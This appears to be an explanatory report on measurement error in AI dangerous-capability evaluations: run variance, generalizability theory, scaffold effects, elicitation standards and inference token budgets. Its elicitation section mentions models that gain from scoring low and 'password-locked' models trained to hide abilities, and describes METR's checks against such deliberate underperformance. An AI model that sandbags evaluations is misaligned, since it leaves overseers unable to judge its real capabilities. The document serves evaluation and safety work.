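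Running each item a few times is still worthwhile, because a single run can't show how much of the variance is noise. The Stanford chapter gives this as the reason for replicating trials. Two runs are enough to estimate R. If they disagree on 14.3% of the items, R is half of that, about 0.072.

How much scores vary between runs of the same question, and how much between questions, differs from test to test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, compares two groups of tasks on which models averaged roughly 83%, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across runs of each table question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic tasks, and extra questions would help more with the table tasks.

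*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that running each MMLU question three times wasted two-thirds of the budget. Spending the same money first on more questions and then on varied wordings halved the error compared with standard single-prompt testing.

### Does the choice of items count as error?

If the cut score refers only to these 100 items, there is no item-sampling error. The standard error with 50 runs is then √(0.0716 / 5,000) = 0.004, and the model is clearly below 0.80 on this test. Whether it is also below 0.80 on the wider range of tasks remains uncertain from the same answers.

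NIST calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), includes an analysis of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do outside the test, so a developer needs generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across the wider range of tasks that the test samples. This is very hard to estimate from a very short test. Anthropic applied its 0.80 line in virology to two long tasks, and no number of attempts at those two could show how the model would have done on a third.

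### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to handle several sources of error at once. In this theory, a facet is a source of error, such as items, graders or occasions. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A decision study uses those estimates to predict the error of a planned test, such as one with twice the items and half the runs.

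The theory also distinguishes relative from absolute error. If several models take the same unusually hard items, all their scores fall and the ranking may not change, so relative error leaves out this shared effect. Absolute error has to include it, because the cut score is fixed and hard items could push a dangerous model's score below it.

In the example above, suppose 0.06 of B is difficulty that all models share and 0.04 is particular to each model. With 100 items and 50 runs, the two standard errors are:

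- relative: √((0.04 + 0.0014) / 100) = 0.020
- absolute: √((0.06 + 0.04 + 0.0014) / 100) = 0.032

Two indices express absolute error as a number between 0 and 1. The index of dependability, Φ (phi), is the variance between examinees divided by that variance plus the absolute error variance. A second version, Φ(λ), takes account of the cut score λ (lambda):

Φ(λ) = (M + (μ − λ)²) / (M + (μ − λ)² + A)

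M is the variance of the models' true scores, μ is their average, and A is the absolute error variance, which is 0.00101. If the true scores average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.05, M is 0.0025 and Φ is 0.71. Φ(λ) is 0.74 with a cut score of 0.80, but rises to 0.97 with a cut score of 0.60 because most of the models are far above 0.60.

Both indices still depend on the group, and readers can easily mistake Φ(λ) for the probability of a correct decision. Zhu tested this reading with pass marks from 4 to 7 points out of 10. The marking model made the right pass-fail decision for 90% to 96% of the answers, while Φ(λ) ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Even with error-free marking, Φ(λ) was only 0.54 to 0.68. For a single model near a cut score, the absolute standard error is easier to interpret.

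Researchers who apply generalizability theory to language models have mostly studied them as graders. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares human and AI graders of a Chinese language exam. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) reports both a relative coefficient and Φ for automated essay scoring, based on 300 writers, two tasks and 24 versions of the scoring system. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), language models and prompts are both facets of the measuring instrument.

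Anand treated the AI system as the thing being measured and analysed 350,000 judgments by nine AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers). Some judges favour particular systems, and only adding judges reduces this error, so reliability with a single judge has a ceiling however many questions a benchmark has. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions, the single-judge ceiling was 0.60 when the analysis included all nine judges and 0.80 when it included only the six current ones.

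When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986. But such a comparison only shows which system is better, and both could fall on the same side of the cut score.

Anand's coefficients concern relative error, which suits rankings. With a fixed cut score, a judge's general leniency also matters because it raises every system's score. In Zhu's study, the marking model overmarked answers by an average of 0.46 points out of 10. Messing calculates the standard error of the score itself, including error from the choice of items, which is closer to what a cut score requires. On MMLU, the conventional standard error was 57% too small.

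### When repeated runs are not independent

Dividing R by K assumes that every run is a fresh draw. Anand found a case where this assumption failed because the service that passed requests to the judges stored their responses. Initially, 99.8% of the repeat runs returned an exact copy of an earlier answer, so the judges looked perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the fault because the log recorded an identifier for each response.

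Agents may also break the assumption that repeated runs are independent, because they act over many steps and can change files. If one run leaves behind notes or half-finished code that the next run can find, the first can affect the result of the second. The evaluator has to restore the whole environment before each run as well as start a new conversation.

Some disturbances, such as a faulty tool or an overloaded server, affect every item at once. Suppose these shift the whole score by about 0.02 from one day to another. If the evaluator does all 50 runs in one day, the standard error in the example rises from 0.032 to 0.038, and further runs that day won't reduce it. Spreading the runs over four days lowers it to 0.033.

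Runs can also look dependent when they are not. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple coin-toss statistics predict, especially for agents. Nguyen and Fithian allow for a similar effect in METR's data by treating runs of one model on one task as correlated, even though each run starts afresh. They do this because equally able models can have very different chances of success on the same task, which makes each model's runs on that task resemble one another.

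Related test items add less information than unrelated ones. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, so they give less information about an unfamiliar kind of task than 228 unrelated tasks would.

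## Prompts, tools and scaffolds

An examination board gives every candidate the same instructions, time and permitted aids, a practice called standardised administration. If nothing else differs between two candidates, a gap in their scores should reflect a gap in ability.

AI developers don't always test models under the same conditions. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, biologists working with Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 critical failures. Those with Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those with Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Anthropic acknowledges that the time allowed may explain some of the differences, so the averages can't show which model helped most. A threshold of 1.8 failures is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies how many days participants have.

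A school could solve this problem by fixing the time limit, but evaluators of AI models must also decide which parts of the setup belong to the examinee and which are test conditions.

### What is the examinee?

In an exam, the examinee is a person, and the clock and the calculator are conditions of the test. In an AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent of the person is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. But the weights are only a file, so someone has to run them, put the question into a prompt and choose the settings. A task with many steps also needs a scaffold.

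*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of agent test results, defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold, because the same model can score very differently with another scaffold. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines a system more narrowly, by features such as its architecture, version and any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). It treats tools, settings and computing budget as part of the system's "operational context".

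Either boundary can work for a leaderboard, but a capability threshold needs one that fits the harm in question:

| What the evaluator tests | Whose use of the model it resembles |
|---|---|
| Bare weights with a plain prompt | Almost nobody's |
| Weights with a scaffold | Company staff, or customers who build their own agents |
| The product with its safeguards | An ordinary user |
| A fine-tuned version with any scaffold | A thief, or anyone who downloads openly published weights |

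Testing a product with its safeguards on would be circular if the threshold decides whether the model needs safeguards. A model trained to refuse every virology question would score zero, and the developer could conclude that the refusal training was unnecessary. Anthropic avoids this by also testing "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the safety training. Many of its dangerous-capability results for Opus 4.6 come from whichever version scored highest.

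A threshold about possible harm applies to the weights plus whatever the people in the threat scenario could add to them, as METR (2024) argues in a set of example guidelines for testing. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them, and so can the developer's employees. Even if the weights are secure, the users of a popular product will try many prompts and tools, and evaluators can't easily put an upper limit on what they will find. If the threshold concerns automated AI research, the system to test is the version that the company's staff use, with the best tools they have.

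### Typical and maximal performance

Lee Cronbach, who helped create generalizability theory, distinguished between maximum and typical performance in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*. An arithmetic exam measures how well people can do when they try their hardest, while a personality questionnaire measures what they usually do. The two can differ a lot. For example, a driver might park perfectly during a driving test but carelessly afterwards.

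A company choosing a model to answer customers' emails cares mostly about typical performance. Testing a model against a danger threshold requires measuring its maximum performance, because one person who finds the right prompt or scaffold may be enough to cause the harm.

A model's maximum score is the highest average score it could get with any scaffold that the relevant people could build. Evaluators can try only a few of these scaffolds, so the best score they find is, apart from chance errors, a lower bound on the maximum. If that score is above the cut score, the maximum is too, but if it is below, the maximum could be on either side.

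This is a problem for rule-out evaluations. In the earlier example, dangerous models passed 95% of the time and harmless ones 20%, so a failure divided the odds of danger by 16. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the scaffold is so poor that any model would fail with it. A dangerous model then fails 33.5% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.95) and a harmless one 86% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.20), so a failure divides the odds of danger by only 2.6.

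Exam candidates normally want to pass, so they revise, practise on old papers and try hard on the day. Examination boards can therefore leave most of the effort of reaching top performance to them. But a developer or a model may gain from a low score, so evaluators have to draw out the model's best performance themselves, which they call elicitation.

### How much the scaffold changes a score

Early studies of test conditions looked at the wording and layout of prompts. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that small formatting changes, such as to spacing or separators, could shift the accuracy of one openly available model by up to 76 percentage points. Seventh-graders had earlier shown a milder form of this weakness, doing much worse on addition problems written horizontally. More recent studies of agents look mainly at scaffolds, which can change much more than the appearance of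 a question.

A change of scaffold can move a model across a cut score. On the kernel task, where a 300-fold speedup is the threshold for 40 hours of work, Claude Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic took the result as a sign that current tools were limiting the model's performance.

Both figures come from a single task, and each is the model's best result. Anthropic's account of the task doesn't explain how the experimental scaffold worked or how many attempts the model had with it. More attempts tend to raise the best result, so a difference in the number of attempts could account for some of the gap.

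Coding leaderboards suggest that the same model often scores very differently with different scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses results on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of 500 problems, or 34% to 63%. With a cut score of 50%, it could have passed or failed depending on the scaffold.

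These results come from many submissions rather than a controlled experiment, and some of the differences have other causes. When a team submitted the same scaffold and model more than once, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points. In one case, three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. A scaffold's name therefore describes the test conditions poorly, because its makers keep changing the scaffold.

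In small experiments, chance variation can look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when only the scaffold changed. But when the researchers repeated one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tests under identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a change half as large as the biggest scaffold effect they found.

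Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a larger and more controlled comparison of three scaffolds, using five models and 139 general-assistant questions. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets a model act, look at the result and repeat. The other two make the model plan first, and one of them also has it review its progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, or by 14 points if runs that crashed because of a software fault count as wrong answers.

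The results didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Opus 4.7 gained more from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions than Anthropic's two smaller models did. GPT-5.5, by contrast, varied by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. The comparison is flawed because ReAct came with a web browser while the other scaffolds had a search tool, so some of the gap may be due to the tools. A developer who wants to know the model's maximum can still use the result, because attackers can choose their tools too.

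A more elaborate scaffold isn't always better. A critic argued in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR underestimates progress because it doesn't test models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these tools with METR's own scaffolding, then redrew the data at random many times to check the differences. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the redraws for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% for GPT-5.

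In contrast, *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5% when it used Anthropic's own scaffold instead of the benchmark's general one. That test covered only ten scenarios, so METR's result probably deserves more weight, but the two also used different tasks and baseline scaffolds. METR suggests that it got its result because people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, while its tests run without anyone present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply.

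Scaffolds also affect how a model reaches its answers. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.6 had to reproduce the results of scientific papers. It read the answer off an image of a chart in 31% of runs with one scaffold and in 3% with Claude Code. Scaffolds may affect simple recall less, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found no significant drop in performance on factual questions about AI when models used various scaffolds. A scaffold is therefore likely to matter more for a long laboratory-planning task than for a virology quiz.

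### Averaging over scaffolds

Generalizability theory can treat the scaffold as another source of error, alongside items and runs. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this for 22 agent benchmarks. Their formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models is, in simplified notation,

reliability = V / (V + I/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

V is the variance of the lasting differences between models. I is how much the models' relative standing changes from task to task, S is how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and R is the remaining noise. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds.

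Suppose V = 1, I = 1, S = 0.5 and R = 3.3. With 100 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.0165), or 0.78. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.80, because the 0.25 from the scaffolds remains. Using the same 200 runs for 50 tasks with four scaffolds gives 0.86.

The real data show the same pattern. On nine of the benchmarks, the reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability for ranking models by at most about 0.10, and on one benchmark of web tasks only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

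Absolute error also matters when a model is judged against a cut score, and it includes any boost that a scaffold gives to every model. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they studied.

Adding scaffolds in this way gives a better estimate of a model's average across scaffolds, which is closer to typical than to maximal performance. Suppose a model scores 30% with each of three scaffolds and 90% with a fourth. Its average is 45%, but the 90% matters more for a danger threshold because anyone with the fourth scaffold can get that performance.

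### Calculators and extra time

Examination boards already decide which aids to allow by asking what the test is supposed to measure. A test of mental arithmetic bans calculators, while a physics exam may allow them because examiners learn little about a candidate's physics from slips in long division. Boards also offer accommodations, such as large print for a candidate with poor eyesight, to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

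Much elicitation resembles a testing accommodation. METR's guidelines list "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit on capability. For example, a bug may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. Evaluators should repair such failures or count the run as a success. While comparing scaffolds, METR found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored those runs.

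The comparison with calculators is less helpful for deciding which scaffolds to allow, because a scaffold can suit one model and hinder another, while a calculator works the same way for every candidate. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks the best. Giving both models the same scaffold would therefore put one at a disadvantage.

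The larger difference is that new scaffolds appear after the test. If a physics student buys a better calculator next year, this year's certificate is still correct, because it certified the student's knowledge of physics. A capability threshold is about what people can do with the model, so a better scaffold next year can make this year's verdict wrong even though the weights haven't changed.

### Fixed scaffolds and the search for better ones

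The simplest remedy is to keep the scaffold constant, as METR does for most of its time-horizon measurements. This makes successive models easier to compare, and anyone with the same scaffold can repeat the test. But the score describes the model only with that scaffold. As other scaffolds improve, the score may increasingly understate what people can get the model to do.

Evaluators can instead try several scaffolds and report the best result, which suits a danger threshold better. However, the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the model's true score. If a model's true score is 70% with each of five scaffolds and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, the highest of the five will average about 75%, so it is no longer a safe lower bound. METR (2024) recommends improving the setup on a separate set of development tasks before running the real test. Evaluators can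 also choose the scaffold on those tasks, so that luck in the choice doesn't inflate the final score.

Neither approach settles how hard the evaluators should try, but METR's guidelines set a standard. Evaluators fix spurious failures wherever they occur, and use the development tasks to work on the failures that seem real. They then read every test run that got less than the best possible score and explain why it fell short. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking that declaration by asking another team to try.

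Some of the rules guard against a deliberately low score. Evaluators may not lower the total by choosing which runs to repeat or exclude. They can also check the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. METR had not run a full evaluation with these guidelines when it published them, and called them informed guesses.

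The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers elicitation. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, so it regulates the weights and the scaffold is a condition of the test. According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. It must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects others to use it. Possible measures include better tools, scaffolds and prompts, fine-tuning, and more computation.

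Requiring "state of the art" elicitation is sensible when scaffolds keep improving, but compliance is hard to check because the standard keeps changing. Elicitation also depends partly on skill and judgment. The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for prompts and scaffolds but treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) would require developers to state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. They think developers can't yet justify many such assumptions well.

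Readers can't judge the elicitation if a report omits the test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic evaluations of models that can reason at length before answering, and found that only 21.2% of the full papers disclosed whether the researchers had switched this reasoning on. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such settings, which would help readers interpret a low score but wouldn't improve the elicitation.

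A safety margin allows for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. The experimental scaffold made Opus 4.6's best speedup about 2.25 times as large. If Anthropic had divided the 300-fold line by 2.25, it would have acted at a 133-fold speedup, which the model reached with the standard scaffold. But Anthropic could calculate that factor only after it had the better scaffold. In a companion report, METR (2024) used experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to try to estimate future gains. Margins based on old models may be too small for new ones, since Starace found no general tendency for scaffold effects to shrink as models improve.

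Anthropic has also asked its staff to judge the margin, surveying 16 employees on whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It found that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it reported the final count as 0 of 16. Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, so the procedure could correct errors in only one direction.

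Developers can also test a model again when better scaffolds appear. A framework text on METR's website (2025), based partly on the EU code, sets trigger points for new evaluations during development and deployment, and calls for safety margins. With retesting, a margin has to cover only the improvements that people make before the next test. Retesting helps most while the developer still controls the weights. Once the weights are published or stolen, a new test may reveal the danger, but the developer can no longer add safeguards to other people's copies.

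## Inference compute and the score as a curve

Even with a fixed scaffold, evaluators have to decide when to stop a model that is still working on a task. Most limit inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, by capping tokens, though some cap steps, hours or money instead. An examination board makes a similar choice when it sets the length of an exam, but the choice has larger effects for AI models, because a recent model may keep solving more tasks as the cap rises to 10 to 50 times its usual level.

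### How more computation raises a score

A model can use extra tokens to reason for longer, which lets it follow an idea, notice a contradiction and start again. If it has tools, it can take more steps, such as running a program, reading the error message and fixing the fault. It can also check its work before submitting it. A single long attempt can combine all of these, or the same tokens can be split among several short attempts by different copies of the model.

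McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, treat the score as a function of the budget. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For each attempt, they record how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the score at a budget of c tokens is then

S(c) = attempts solved within c tokens / all attempts

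Suppose a model makes five attempts. Four succeed, after 0.4, 1.5, 8 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. S is 0.2 at 1 million tokens, 0.4 at 2 million, 0.6 at 10 million and 0.8 at 50 million. All four scores describe the same five attempts, so a cut score of 0.5 has no meaning until someone fixes c.

By this definition S can never fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in attempts where the model got no feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The curve therefore overstates how well a model performs for a user who can't tell which answer is right.

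Extra time also helps people in exams, but only up to a point. A slow reader may gain a lot from 50% more time, while someone who has answered and checked everything gains nothing from another hour. An exam board can set a limit by which most candidates have finished, and extending it further hardly affects who passes. AI evaluators often can't find such a limit. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual small inference budgets to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

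### Two models and one cut score

Here are the scores of two invented models. Model A gains 0.04 for every tenfold increase in tokens, and model B gains 0.20.

| Budget (tokens) | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The curves cross at about 18 million tokens. If the cut score is 0.50, both models score below it at 1 million tokens, and A looks like the greater concern because its score is higher. At 100 million tokens, B is above the cut score and A is still below it. If the cut score is 0.38, only A reaches it at 1 million tokens. A developer that always tests with 1 million tokens could put its strongest safeguards on A, even though B scores higher at 100 million.

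In AISI's tests, newer models usually did better than older ones at small budgets and pulled further ahead at large ones, so their curves mostly spread apart rather than crossing. When that happens, testing at a small budget ranks the models correctly but understates the newest model's lead.

### What AISI found on cyber tasks

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

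AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by the same amount, the gain would be about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, and the model would reach a cut score of 20% at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model was far below the cut score.

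The token budget also changes time horizons a great deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, puts the 80% time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so the models would miss a cut score of one working day with the smaller budget and pass it with the larger one. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours when the institute described it in May.

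A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that tasks that take people ten times as long need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied widely. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI nevertheless kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Without it, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for drawing a trend but wrong for setting a danger threshold, because it is known to lower scores. Even the trend depends on the limit, since growth for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at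 50 million tokens.

### Where extra tokens help less

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
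| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large and less than doubled. By contrast, HealthBench's budget grew about 600-fold with almost no effect on the score. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

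Feedback explains some of the differences. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. A hacker finds out within seconds whether an attack has worked, while someone trying to grow a virus may wait for days. The inference budget may therefore matter more for a cyber threshold than for a biological one. The feedback in a test should match what an attacker would get.

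*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots security agents' scores against dollars spent. It uses finished attempts to calculate what each agent would have scored with a smaller budget. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending. On a defensive test, in which agents search a company's logs for signs of an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some lower-scoring runs. Extra spending on that test often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the crucial clue.

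Agents that train other AI models also show diminishing returns. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), the first half of the token budget raised the score on a coding benchmark by 51.8 points, and the second half raised it by 9.8. On harder tasks, more tokens helped agents refine their initial strategy but did not lead them to a better one. Evaluators can't count on a larger budget to reveal a hidden ability, but they have to test with a larger budget to find out whether it does.

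### The budget for the sequence-design test

In September 2026, outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 questioned the resource limits in Anthropic's sequence-design test. The test gave models one million tokens and two hours of tool use, and gave people two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the models. They priced a million tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour.

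Those prices imply a larger gap, because two to three hours of work at these rates cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the model's $50. The $50 is the price of a million tokens of output, and the text a model reads costs much less. But the two sides were almost equal in hours. The reviewers have the better argument for a threshold about replacing experts, because such a threshold concerns what a project gets for its money. Equal hours would be the natural rule for a contest.

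The reviewers' objection affects the verdict only if the model would have scored higher with more tokens. Anthropic ran a second version of the test with two million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But it also gave the model eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the budget. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how scores change with it, or justify the current one. Scores at 1, 3 and 10 million tokens, with nothing else changed, would largely settle whether more tokens raise the score.

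Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. Besides this test, it relied heavily on weaknesses that experts found while working with the model, such as poor strategic judgement. The reviewers agreed that the model was probably below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that time-limited tests may miss risks from general improvements that make biological research more productive.

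### Three ways to fix the budget

The inference budget can be set equal to the cost of a human expert. By the reviewers' figures, a model in the sequence-design test would get $300 to $750, which buys 6 to 15 million output tokens at $50 per million. This rule suits thresholds defined by human work, because an employer choosing between a person and a model would compare their costs. It fits less well when experts are rare. Anthropic's higher biological threshold is about replacing scarce talent, and a group that can't recruit a specialist at any wage might be willing to spend ten times a specialist's usual wage on a model.

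Another rule sets the budget at what a plausible attacker could afford. This ties the budget directly to the harm, but someone has to specify the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues note that the high-budget end of the curve is informative about well-resourced groups and the low-budget end about people with little money. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so someone with little money could pay for one. The evaluator has to spend more, because a test needs many tasks and repeated attempts. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at $10 per attempt, and $355,000 if the attacker can spend $1,000 per attempt.

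Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose $2 attempts succeed 5% of the time, $10 attempts 40%, and $50 attempts 50%. The cost per success is then $40, $25 and $100, respectively. AISI recommends the budget with the lowest cost per success, here $10, to avoid paying for useless tokens. This budget may be too small for a danger threshold, since an attacker with one valuable target may prefer the better odds at $50.

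*Where the curve flattens.* An evaluator can keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, which comes closest to measuring the model's maximum performance. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, judged by the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(c) − S(c/2)) / log₁₀(2)

with S in percentage points. If the last doubling raises the score from 60.0 to 60.2, g is 0.2 / 0.301, or about 0.7, and the curve counts as flat. If it raises the score to 60.4, g is 1.3 and the curve is still rising.

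The rule is very sensitive to chance. Most of the study's curves outside cybersecurity come from about 500 attempts, so one or two late successes decide the result. On FrontierMath, each curve comes from only 60 attempts, and a single success in the last doubling gives a g of 5.5. A flat curve can also have different causes. On the simulated network attack, Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview's flattened near the top of the scale.

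Many curves don't flatten within the tested range. On AISI's set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers a reason. Early reasoning models probably stopped improving at about the maximum reasoning length used in their training, say 100,000 tokens, so anyone who knew that length knew roughly where to stop the test. Some newer models keep improving well beyond their training length, and Tillman expects that many will have an extremely high ceiling or none. Outsiders usually don't know the training length either.

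AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still complete harder tasks when it gets more tokens. It is also developing ways to forecast results at large token budgets from runs at smaller ones. Such forecasts would make the third rule practical, but a score that rises steadily up to 10 million tokens may not keep rising to 100 million.

### When tokens get cheaper

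A fixed dollar budget buys more tokens when prices fall, so a model's score at that budget can rise without any change in its weights. If a million tokens cost $10 on average, an attacker with $100 can buy 10 million tokens, and model B from the example scores 0.40, below the cut score of 0.50. If the price drops to $2, the same $100 buys 50 million tokens, and B scores 0.54.

List prices for an existing model rarely fall that fast. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) followed thousands of models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the list price of a given model fell by about 7% a year. At that rate, a fivefold drop would take 23 years. Nearly all the savings came in steps, as new models offered more capability at a similar price.

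*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the leading models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they are larger and reason for longer. An attacker with a fixed budget may be unable to afford this year's best performance but able to buy it next year from a cheaper model.

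Researchers disagree about how quickly the cost of reaching a given score will fall. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve models mainly by teaching them to use longer answers well, so the gains stay expensive each time someone uses them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given capability falls quickly and that Ord's argument rests on limited data. If Ord is right, it will take longer for poorer attackers to be able to afford a score that takes 50 million tokens.

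Falling prices affect the three budget rules differently. Under the equal-cost rule, the token allowance grows as long as token prices fall faster than wages. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives an output price of $50 per million tokens for the June models, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $40 for the November model. A $600 allowance would have bought fewer than 6 million output tokens from Mythos Preview, 12 million from Mythos 5 and 15 million from Mythos 5.2.

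The attacker rule changes in the same way, but people who run published or stolen weights pay for hardware and electricity instead of the developer's list price, so their costs can fall even if the list price stays the same.

The point where the curve flattens doesn't depend on prices, because it is measured in tokens. But a score at that point may describe performance that almost nobody can afford. If a curve flattened at 10 billion tokens and a million tokens cost $10, one attempt would cost $100,000.

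### A threshold with a score and a budget

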